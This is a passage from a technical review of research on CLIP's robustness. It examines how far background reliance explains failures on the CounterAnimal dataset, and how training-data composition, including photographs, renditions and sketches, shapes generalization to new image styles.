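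In the last step, a CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M classified every photograph, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. An animal stayed in the dataset if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy supplied the animal's "easy" photographs, and the one with the lowest supplied the "hard" ones. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Because photographs were selected by background rather than individually, the hard group includes many that the model got right.

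### Results by animal and by model

The table gives the selecting model's accuracy on seven of the animals, and the gap between easy and hard photographs for two other CLIP models.

| Animal | Easy and hard background | Easy | Hard | Gap | Gap, OpenAI ViT-B/32 | Gap, LAION-400M ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear | snow, grass | 97.6% | 70.9% | 26.7 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Vulture | sky, tree | 87.8% | 41.8% | 45.9 | 22.4 | 15.3 |
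| Flamingo | water, sky | 79.7% | 55.5% | 24.3 | 46.6 | 9.2 |
| Dung beetle | earth, human hand | 56.9% | 17.0% | 39.9 | 31.4 | 43.6 |
| Black stork | grass, sky | 77.8% | 14.8% | 63.0 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Water snake | water, ground | 68.9% | 1.2% | 67.6 | 64.3 | 37.2 |
| Beaver | water, grass | 84.5% | 67.0% | 17.5 | 0.8 | −2.7 |

OpenAI's ViT-B/32 also does better on the easy photographs for 43 of the 45 animals, but the size of the gap between easy and hard photographs is much less consistent across models. The black stork has one of the largest gaps in the model used to select the photographs and a small one in the other two. On flamingos, OpenAI's model has nearly twice the selecting model's gap. Where one CLIP model fails badly is therefore only a rough guide to where another will.

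The next table shows averages in which each animal counts equally.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
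| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, larger images | DFN-5B | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger models have smaller gaps. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap falls from 24.2 points for a ViT-B/32 to 10.6 for the largest model. More data of the same kind helps little. Increasing the training set from 400 million to two billion pairs reduced the ViT-B/16's gap by only about one point. Stricter filtering helps more. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, which is more strictly filtered and has about half as many pairs as LAION-2B, has a gap of 9.4 points, compared with 16.0 for the same model trained on LAION-2B.

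Wang, Lin and colleagues overstate their results when they also conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP to the backgrounds in CounterAnimal, the reverse of the usual result. As with effective robustness, the fair comparison is between models that do equally well on the easy photographs. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 does nearly five points better on the hard photographs than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (85.0% on easy and 75.0% on hard, against 85.4% and 70.3%). But an ImageNet ViT-B/32 (79.8% and 64.4%) is level with a DataComp ViT-B/16 (80.4% and 64.2%), and the old ImageNet network VGG-11 is level with OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The ImageNet models also have an advantage because they trained on roughly 1,300 labelled photographs of each of these animals.

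LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two large vision-language models from 2023, pass the output of a CLIP-style image encoder to a language model. To save computing time, Wang, Lin and colleagues gave them only 20 labels per animal, the ones that the selecting model confused most. They asked for the main object in the image and scored each label by how probable the language model found it as the answer. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell 8.3 points, from 48.0% on the easy photographs to 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA's fell 10.0 points, from 40.1% to 30.1%. On the same task, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model fell 14.3 points from 86.4%. Relative to their accuracy on the easy photographs, MiniGPT-4 and CLIP each lost about 17%, and LLaVA lost 25%.

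### What selection with CLIP does to the results

Choosing a model's best and worst backgrounds exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose a model's true accuracy on an animal is 60% against each of five backgrounds, and there are 130 photographs per background. By chance alone, its measured accuracy on the best and worst backgrounds would differ by about ten points on average, which is easily enough for the animal to enter the dataset.

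The model used to select the photographs has a gap of 30 points, while three other CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 encoder have gaps of 22 to 24, so six to eight points seem to come from choosing photographs with that particular network. When Wang, Lin and colleagues averaged over OpenAI's 80 wordings of the label prompt instead of using one, the selecting model's gap shrank to 23.5 points. They infer that the selection had mainly overfitted to the prompt rather than to the network. But the other three models' gaps also shrank, to between 17 and 20 points, so the selecting model still has a larger gap than the others.

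These tests show every model the same photographs, so adding more models cannot separate the effect of the background from the effect of a difficult photograph. If the hard group happens to contain blurrier or more awkwardly posed animals, other models will fail on them too. Agreement between models does rule out a quirk of one network. New photographs of the same animals and backgrounds would be a better check against chance, though poses that usually go with a background would still differ between the groups.

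Wang, Lin and colleagues also made a second version of the dataset, CounterAnimal-I, by repeating the selection with an ImageNet ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. This version makes the comparison with ImageNet classifiers clearer.

| Model | Gap when CLIP selected | Gap when ResNet-50 selected |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
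| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The ImageNet models' gaps grow by more than half, so these models' apparent advantage depends on which kind of model selected the photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of model learn different spurious features, which is probably part of the explanation. But some photographs are evidently harder for both kinds. OpenAI's models have almost the same gap on both versions, and of nine animals that the researchers compare, eight have the same easy background in both versions, although seven have different hard backgrounds.

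Some independent evidence suggests that unusual backgrounds matter. Wang, Lin and colleagues searched LAION-5B for the names of 44 of the animals and counted backgrounds among the 100 best matches for each. The easy background was more common for 36 of the animals. For the ice bear, they counted 17 pictures with snow and one with grass. The best matches are not a random sample of the training data, and the counts are a poor guide to the size of an accuracy gap. Water snakes appeared on water in 34 pictures and on the ground in 29, yet the accuracy of the model used to select the photographs differs by 68 points between the two backgrounds. The word "water" in the label is a more likely cause of that gap than the rarity of the background.

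### Removing the background

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) hid the background to test whether it causes the gap. They used a segmentation model, which divides a picture into separate objects, to replace everything outside the animal with grey. They then cropped the picture to the animal and enlarged it to full size. The gap of a CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They conclude that the hard photographs are substantially harder for reasons other than the background.

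The method used the correct label to choose among the objects in a picture, taking the one that CLIP scored as most likely to be the right animal. This could favour patches of background that go with the label, but a version that chose the object without the label left nearly the same gap, 8.8 points. On Waterbirds, a dataset with correct outlines, the label-based choice missed the bird in only 5 of 100 sampled images.

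Rubinstein and colleagues also used AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes an outline of the object as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is a weaker test because AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels and may use them. The models with the smallest gaps, a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, are more informative. Hiding the background left their gaps almost unchanged, at around 10 and 6 points.

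Differences in posture and colour may also make the hard photographs harder. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, whereas one in water is usually standing, and vultures in trees have their wings folded. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer, and CounterAnimal compares photographs of both on snow and on grass. In the LAION-5B search, grass was slightly more common than snow for both animals, so a rare background does not explain their gaps of 41 and 29 points in the model used to select the photographs. Their summer colouring might, and it would remain if the background were removed.

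Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked for the cause of individual errors instead. Their method groups similar patches of an image, blocks CLIP's ViT-B/16 from using each group in turn, and measures how far the image's similarity to the predicted label falls. They then checked whether the most influential regions lay on the animal or on the background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they traced only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background. In about 60% of the errors, the model confused similar-looking categories, such as labelling a jaguar as a cheetah.

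Multiplying these figures gives background-driven errors on 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. The difference of 1.4 points is about a tenth of the model's 14.5-point gap. This is probably an underestimate. If snow usually helps CLIP prefer "ice bear" over "brown bear", CLIP may label a polar bear on grass "brown bear" based on the animal's shape alone. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, because the grass didn't support the wrong answer. Rubinstein and colleagues' experiment captures this effect, because hiding the background in both groups removes the snow's help from the easy photographs too.

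### Changing the background behind the same object

Editing a picture measures the effect of the background more directly, since the object stays roughly the same. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water scenes, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. Results are usually reported as worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and scene. Rubinstein and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 83.6% on this measure, and 96.0% when they hid the scene. CLIP often classifies objects correctly on unusual backgrounds when the categories are broad. On ImageNet-9, where objects from nine broad categories appear on backgrounds from other categories, the same model scored 91.9%, and 95.2% with the background hidden.

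The earlier *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) did not select images by CLIP's errors. It used the internal features of an ImageNet classifier to mark regions in over a million photographs. Paid workers judged whether each of 5,000 features belonged to the object and classed 630 as spurious, such as the mountains behind an alpine ibex. Singla and colleagues then added noise to selected regions and measured how much accuracy 42 models lost. They found that zero-shot CLIP models with transformer encoders were highly susceptible to spurious features. This supports the suspicion behind CounterAnimal, although noise is a poor substitute for a natural change of scene.

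The largest experiment of this kind is COVAR, a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues built with an image-editing model. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and put each object into 20 scenes, from beaches to kitchens, which gave 33,000 images. The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing in three categories to more than 50 points in three others. The average drop also includes the effect of any damage that the editing did to the objects.

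According to the same error analysis as before, the background drove 15.6% of the model's errors on these images, more than twice the share in CounterAnimal. That is still a minority, and confusions between similar categories remained the most common cause. Agarwal and colleagues then made the objects smaller, changed the viewpoint or flipped the images:

| Change (CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI) | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by background |
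|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| Also mirrored left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Also a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| Also a different object size | 25.0% | 33.9% |

A new viewpoint and a different object size each roughly halve accuracy, but only the change in size makes the background much more influential. An unusual background is therefore more likely to cause errors when the object is small. CounterAnimal excludes photographs in which the animal fills too little of the frame, so it probably understates the effect of this combination.

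Across 18 CLIP and SigLIP models, accuracy on images with new backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%, and a DFN-5B model scored highest. Newer models do not always rely less on the background. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gets 52.1% of these images wrong, and the background drives 14.0% of those errors, or about 7% of all images. The SigLIP 2 model with the same patch size gets fewer images wrong (45.2%), but the background drives 36.0% of its errors, or about 16% of all images.

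### Training the background out

The structure of the embeddings suggests why backgrounds have an effect at all. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, embedded an object alone ($v_a$), a background alone ($v_b$) and the two combined ($v_{ab}$). They measured how close the combined embedding is to the sum of the other two:

$$S=\frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

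A score of 1 means that the combined embedding points in exactly the direction of the sum. Over 300,000 combinations, ViT-B/16 encoders averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.72 for a standard ImageNet model. (All embeddings of natural images lie in a fairly narrow range of directions, which may raise these scores by different amounts in different models.)

If an image's embedding is roughly the sum of a vector $v_a$ for the animal and a vector $v_b$ for the background, its similarity to a text $t$ is roughly proportional to $v_a\cdot t+v_b\cdot t$. A snowy background then adds about the same amount to the "ice bear" score whichever animal is in the photograph, and this can be enough to change CLIP's answer.

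Zaazou and Thomas use the same property to remove the background. They paste an object onto $K$ random scenes and average the embeddings:

$$\bar v\approx v_a+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_b^{(k)}$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the average of all backgrounds, which is the same for every object and so does not bias the prediction toward any label. The variance around that average is proportional to $1/K$. They then train the encoder to produce this averaged embedding for the object in any new scene.

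The method raised zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.3% to 72.1% for a CLIP ViT-B/16, and from 50.9% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2. The gains were much larger when a new classifier was trained on data in which every water bird appeared on water and every land bird on land. CLIP's worst-group accuracy then rose from 24.5% to 91.8%. That result is useful to anyone training a classifier on biased data, but it mostly reflects a shortcut the new classifier learned, so the zero-shot figures are better evidence about CLIP itself.

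The improvement also appeared on natural photographs. SigLIP 2 had a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 36.3% when distinguishing bramblings from bulbuls in CounterAnimal. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the background was leading the model to choose the wrong bird. Training it to ignore backgrounds raised the accuracy to 56.7%, still low enough to suggest that the task remained difficult. However, an encoder that ignores backgrounds becomes worse at recognising scenes. The training also works only for cues that are separate from the object, so it could not correct for an arctic fox's summer coat.

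### How much of the failure is due to the background

For a ViT-L/14 of the 2021 type, hiding the background removes 6.5 points (43%) of the 15.0-point gap between CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs. This share may be somewhat too high, because cropping also enlarges small animals, or too low where traces of the scene remain around the outline. The error analysis, which used a smaller model, gives about 10% but leaves out the effect of losing helpful backgrounds. These results suggest that reliance on the background explains up to about two-fifths of the gap, and that the rest comes from photographs that are harder to classify for other reasons. For the best models trained on strictly filtered data, nearly all of the remaining gap seems to come from such photographs.

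CounterAnimal is therefore better evidence that CLIP fails on these photographs than of why it fails. The edited images are strong evidence that backgrounds affect CLIP's answers, sometimes by more than 50 points for a single category. How rare a background is in web pictures helps predict the direction of the effect, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts which categories will have the largest drops.

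## Retraining CLIP on controlled data

Editing a photograph can show that the background affects CLIP's answer, but not how the model came to depend on it. Finding that out requires changing the training, so researchers train new CLIP models from scratch on datasets that differ in one respect and test them all on the same images. If everything else is the same, a consistent difference in accuracy must come from what they changed. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use small networks and fewer than 60 million image-text pairs, compared with OpenAI's 400 million.

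### An early argument about captions

Five months after CLIP's release, Gal (2021) argued in *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car* that CLIP's robustness depends on how its makers chose the training data. CLIP learns to ignore whatever people leave out of their captions. For example, suppose two photographs both have the caption "I took a picture of my dog", with the dog on the left in one and on the right in the other. Training pulls both images' embeddings toward that caption's, so the image encoder learns to ignore where the dog is. Similarly, the embeddings of a sketch and a photograph of a banana end up close together if people describe them in similar words.

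That is a problem if the user needs information that captions leave out. Gal imagines many dashboard photographs with captions about the black car in front. Some show a red traffic light and some a green one, but the captions are the same, so the model learns to ignore the colour of the light. Gal reports, without giving figures, that CLIP did very badly at telling red lights from green.

As Gal admits, this account is too simple, because other captions of similar scenes do mention the lights. The linear classifier's success on handwritten digits also shows that the encoder can keep details that captions rarely describe. Researchers can still test the argument. If CLIP copes with sketches because its training data contains captioned sketches, it should do much worse when trained without them.

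### Language or data

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) lists five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. It compares models by effective robustness. Earlier work had ruled out size, since training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness.

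Fang and colleagues needed a dataset with both captions and category labels to separate the effect of captions from that of images. ImageNet's photographs have labels but no captions, but many came from Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The researchers used the addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written. After removing profanity and images that were not in the standard training set, they had 463,622 captioned photographs, which they called ImageNet-Captions. The text includes the correct category's name for 94% of them.

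Fang and colleagues then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the labels. The two models followed roughly the same trend under distribution shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models. Because half a million captions may be too few to learn language from, they repeated the experiment with OpenAI's trained text encoder, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

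Of these models, the best one trained on the original captions got only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and even a real difference in robustness might be hard to see with scores this low. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. CLIP does become more robust when trained on it. They started with a network that had learned from the pictures alone, by matching differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. They then trained it further on the 11% of pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, using that category as the label.

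| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then labels found by word search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models keep about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift, although the second never used a text encoder. The experiment shows that a model can be as robust as CLIP with very simple use of text, but it does not remove language entirely, because captions helped supply the second model's labels.

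Fang and colleagues also tried over a hundred combinations of prompts and category names on a trained CLIP model. Some raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness was its training images. In this view, captions matter mainly because they make it easy to collect varied images without paying anyone to label them.

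Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training data, but they compared only two sources, YFCC-15M and ImageNet, and did not vary diversity on its own. The two sources also differ in subject matter, photographers and how people selected the pictures.

### Mixing sources of data

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that combining two data sources did not make a CLIP model more robust than training on the better source alone, which suggests that diversity is not enough. The study trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 encoders on six sources: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections drawn from the wider web, LAION and CC-12M. No source was best on every test. The Shutterstock models did best on sketches, and the Reddit models were the most robust on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources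 gave the same trend.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on a mix of 7.5 million image-text pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION. The effective robustness of these models fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from Flickr alone and from LAION alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million pairs. Changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's, so adding pairs from the weaker source made models less robust than training on the better source alone.

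A simplified mathematical model reproduces this result. It has only two categories and represents the training data by a direction $\theta$, along which the categories differ. Two test sets have their own directions, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. With many dimensions and training examples, accuracy on test set $j$ approaches

$$\mathrm{acc}_j=\Phi\left(\rho_j\cos(\theta_j,\theta)\cdot\frac{\rho\,\alpha}{\xi}\right)$$

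where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numbers $\rho_j$ and $\rho$ describe how clearly the categories separate in the test and training data, $\alpha$ grows with the number of training examples, and $\xi$ depends on the training method. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to both accuracies and dividing gives

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)}=\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

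The amount of data and the training method can both make a model more accurate, but they cancel out of the ratio. Only the direction of the training data changes how accuracy on one test set relates to accuracy on the other. Combining two sources makes $\theta$ a weighted average of their directions, and the ratio falls between the ratios for each source alone.

Suppose that photographs lie at 0 degrees and sketches at 60, and that both are equally clear. One training source lies at 10 degrees and another, with more drawings, at 25, so an equal mixture lies at 17.5. If models trained on the first source, the second source and the mixture all get 84.1% on photographs, they get 74.3%, 81.7% and 78.0% on sketches, respectively. The mixture does better than the first source but worse than the second because its direction is the average of theirs. The formula assumes this averaging, so we can't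 use it to determine whether a deep network might learn something from two sources together that neither teaches alone.

Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of two CLIP models, each trained on a different source, and found that the combined model followed the same trend as a single model trained on both sources. A developer could use this method to estimate how a new source would affect robustness before doing a full training run. The method works only for shifts that already have a labelled test set, and Nguyen and colleagues tested it on datasets of at most a few tens of millions of pairs.

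### Removing the closest training images

The Shutterstock models might do well on sketches simply because Shutterstock sells many drawings. CLIP's success on ImageNet-Sketch could likewise come from training images that closely resemble the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing such images and retraining.

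The researchers removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left 200 million image-text pairs, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was. The remaining data was no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

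Deleting the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches. The deleted images therefore account for 5.4 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point advantage over such a model, or 15%. A similar deletion for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close resemblance between training and test images is not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

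A sketch's similarity to the training images still helps predict whether the model will classify it correctly, and does so better than the model's overall accuracy. A LAION-trained model correctly classified 35% of the test sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and 69% of those with almost exact copies in the training data. It still misclassified almost a third of the sketches with near-copies.

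The method's main weakness is that it used CLIP itself to measure similarity, although OpenAI had found CLIP's embeddings unreliable for detecting duplicates. The deletion may therefore have missed some close matches and removed some images that merely showed the same kind of object. The link between similarity and accuracy is also partly circular, because a sketch that CLIP embeds poorly may get both a low similarity score and the wrong label.

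A larger gap in the argument is that the method deletes only the training images closest to the test images. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the method deletes the most similar dog sketches but leaves the less similar ones, along with sketches of cats, chairs and everything else. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed this out and left open whether CLIP could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog.

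### Removing a whole style

The following year, much of the same group removed all the drawings they could find (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They divided images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of these to train classifiers that sorted the rest.

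They wanted clean datasets more than complete ones, so they kept only images that the classifiers labelled with high confidence. At the chosen threshold, 98% of the validation images labelled natural were natural, but more than half of the natural images were discarded. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way because these were also mixed. For example, only 859 of 1,000 images sampled from ImageNet-R were clear renditions.

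The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP models with ViT-B/32 encoders on the cleaned test sets. All four training sets have 57 million images.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

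The model trained without renditions is less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. The second row is the best comparison for judging the cause, because the mixed sets differ from the first set only in the renditions, whereas the random sample also contains many ambiguous images. Replacing 23% of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The researchers did not control which objects the training images showed, so the replacement may have changed those too, but this is unlikely to explain a gain of 23 points because accuracy on natural images stayed nearly constant.

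Training on more photographs does not solve the problem. The researchers trained natural-only models on 4 million to 57 million images and compared each with a model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. At every size, the natural-only model was about 40% as accurate as the other on most rendition sets. The result is therefore more likely to hold for larger datasets too, though OpenAI's dataset is seven times the size of the largest one tested here.

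The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the two experiments removed different things. Renditions made up an estimated 13.9% of the 200 million LAION images before the 2023 deletions and 11.8% of the version with the most images deleted. By the strictest count, at least 11 million remained. So CLIP can manage without the drawings most like the test images if it has millions of other drawings, but it does badly with almost none. The share of a style in the training data is therefore more useful for predicting failures than a search for near-copies.

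The paper makes the stronger claim that training on web data creates only an "illusion" of generalization to new domains. This fairly describes much of CLIP's lead on sketches and cartoons, but 17.8% is still far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions in their training data to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to renditions.

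Drawings also don't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On three sets of photographs, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the natural-only models were about as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data. This suggests that little of CLIP's large lead on ObjectNet came from pictures in other styles, but it doesn't show which photographs helped. Researchers can separate drawings from photographs fairly reliably, but it is much harder to define the property that sets ObjectNet or ImageNet-A apart and remove every image that has it.

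### Four training mixtures

The 2024 experiment either included renditions of all kinds or excluded nearly all of them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, instead tested whether CLIP can recognise a sketched lion after seeing photographs of lions and sketches of other things. They used DomainNet, which has images of 345 categories in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" images (rough doodles). They set aside 15 categories, including lion, banana, saxophone and traffic light, for testing.

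All the models learned all 345 categories from photographs. When sketches were the test style, the four training mixtures were:

- photographs only
- photographs, plus sketches of the 330 other categories
- photographs and the four other styles, but no sketches
- photographs and the four other styles, plus sketches of the 330 other categories

The researchers kept the mixtures similar in size so that models trained on more styles were not also trained on more data. They tested each model on classifying sketches of the 15 test categories, with all 345 labels as options. They repeated the procedure with each of the other styles as the test style. The table gives averages over three training runs with a ResNet-50 encoder. For the last row, they added images of the 15 categories in the test style to the fourth mixture, which provides an upper bound.

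| Training mixture | Sketch | Clip art | Painting | Infographic | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Photographs, some of test style | 19.2% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| All other styles, none of test style | 30.1% | 27.4% | 33.8% | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| All other styles, some of test style | 28.1% | 27.6% | 34.6% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Upper bound | 44.3% | 36.6% | 41.8% | 18.8% | 51.5% |

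Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, closing 43% of the gap to the upper bound, even though the model never trained on DomainNet's sketches. Clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. For paintings, the other styles made almost no difference, perhaps because paintings often have as much detail as photographs and the model had already learned from the photographs most of what it could use.

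The other surprise is that training on sketches of 330 categories did not help the model recognize sketches of the remaining 15. When the training data included all the other styles, accuracy was two points lower with these sketches than without them. That difference is weak evidence by itself, since repeated runs varied by about a point and the test covers only 15 categories. Kempf and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other encoders, another loss and larger sets of captioned photographs. The table gives accuracy on the test sketches.

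| Model and main training set | Photographs only | Photographs, some sketches | Other styles, no sketches | Other styles, some sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-Captions | 19.6% | 16.4% | 31.8% | 28.6% |
| ViT-S/32, ImageNet-Captions | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet-Captions | 11.3% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-50 with SigLIP's loss, ImageNet-Captions | 19.7% | 16.4% | 26.1% | 27.5% |
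| ResNet-50, CC3M | 31.5% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50, CC12M | 48.3% | 41.7% | 51.2% | 51.7% |

When the training data includes no other styles, adding sketches of other categories lowers accuracy in all six versions, though sometimes only slightly. When it includes the other styles, adding the sketches lowers accuracy in three versions and raises it in three. The harm is therefore fairly consistent for a narrow training set but may be close to zero for a varied one. CC12M, the largest of these sets, already contains many sketches and pieces of clip art, so its "photographs only" model is not a pure test of an unseen style. The same would be true of any model trained on ordinary web data.

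### Why some sketches can make things worse

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. Every training sketch belongs to one of 330 categories, so the model can learn that any sketch probably matches one of those 330 names. This rule fails on every test sketch because the test sketches belong to other categories.

Suppose a sketch of a lion has a similarity of 0.25 to the "lion" label and 0.24 to "tiger", and the training set included sketches of tigers but none of lions. If the shortcut adds 0.02 to the similarity between any sketch and the labels that were paired with sketches in training, "tiger" rises to 0.26 and the model chooses it, even though it may have recognised the lion's shape.

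To test this idea, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 categories with sketches of things that were not among the 345 possible answers, so that a preference for those categories could no longer affect the result. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% for the model trained on photographs and some sketches, and from 28.1% to 36.9% for the model also trained on the other styles. At 36.9%, the second model closes 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and the upper bound.

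The replacement sketches came from a different dataset, so they might have been better training material for some other reason. A further experiment makes this less likely. Kempf and colleagues trained on both kinds of sketches and gradually removed sketched categories that were possible answers. Accuracy on the test sketches rose almost steadily, even though the variety of sketched categories was falling. Ordinary classifiers had the same bias.

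This kind of failure depends on the user's list of labels as well as on the training data. If it also occurs in models trained on web data, they would tend to label a drawing of something people seldom draw as something people draw often. The error would disappear if the user left the wrong label off the list. Predicting such errors would require counting the training images of each category separately for each style.

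The experiment also casts some doubt on Fang and colleagues' finding that captions do not matter. Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of images. Varied styles helped the classifiers too, but CLIP was consistently more robust. They cite earlier work and suggest that the richer information in captions may explain the difference. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of captions, because the classifiers also used a different loss and a merged list of 895 categories. The training images still seem to be the largest influence on robustness, but there is now less reason to think they are the only one.

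### The failure on doodles

Models trained on every mixture did poorly on doodles. The best recognised 4.8% of them, compared with 0.3% for guessing. CLIP can learn to recognise doodles, since accuracy reached 51.5% once the model had trained on doodles of the test categories. The model that had seen doodles of only the 330 other categories recognised 50.7% of new doodles in those categories, but 1.7% in the remaining 15. It had learned to recognise doodles of particular things without learning how doodles in general relate to photographs. Someone who knew only that the training data contained many doodles, and photographs of the test categories, would have expected much higher accuracy on doodles of those categories.

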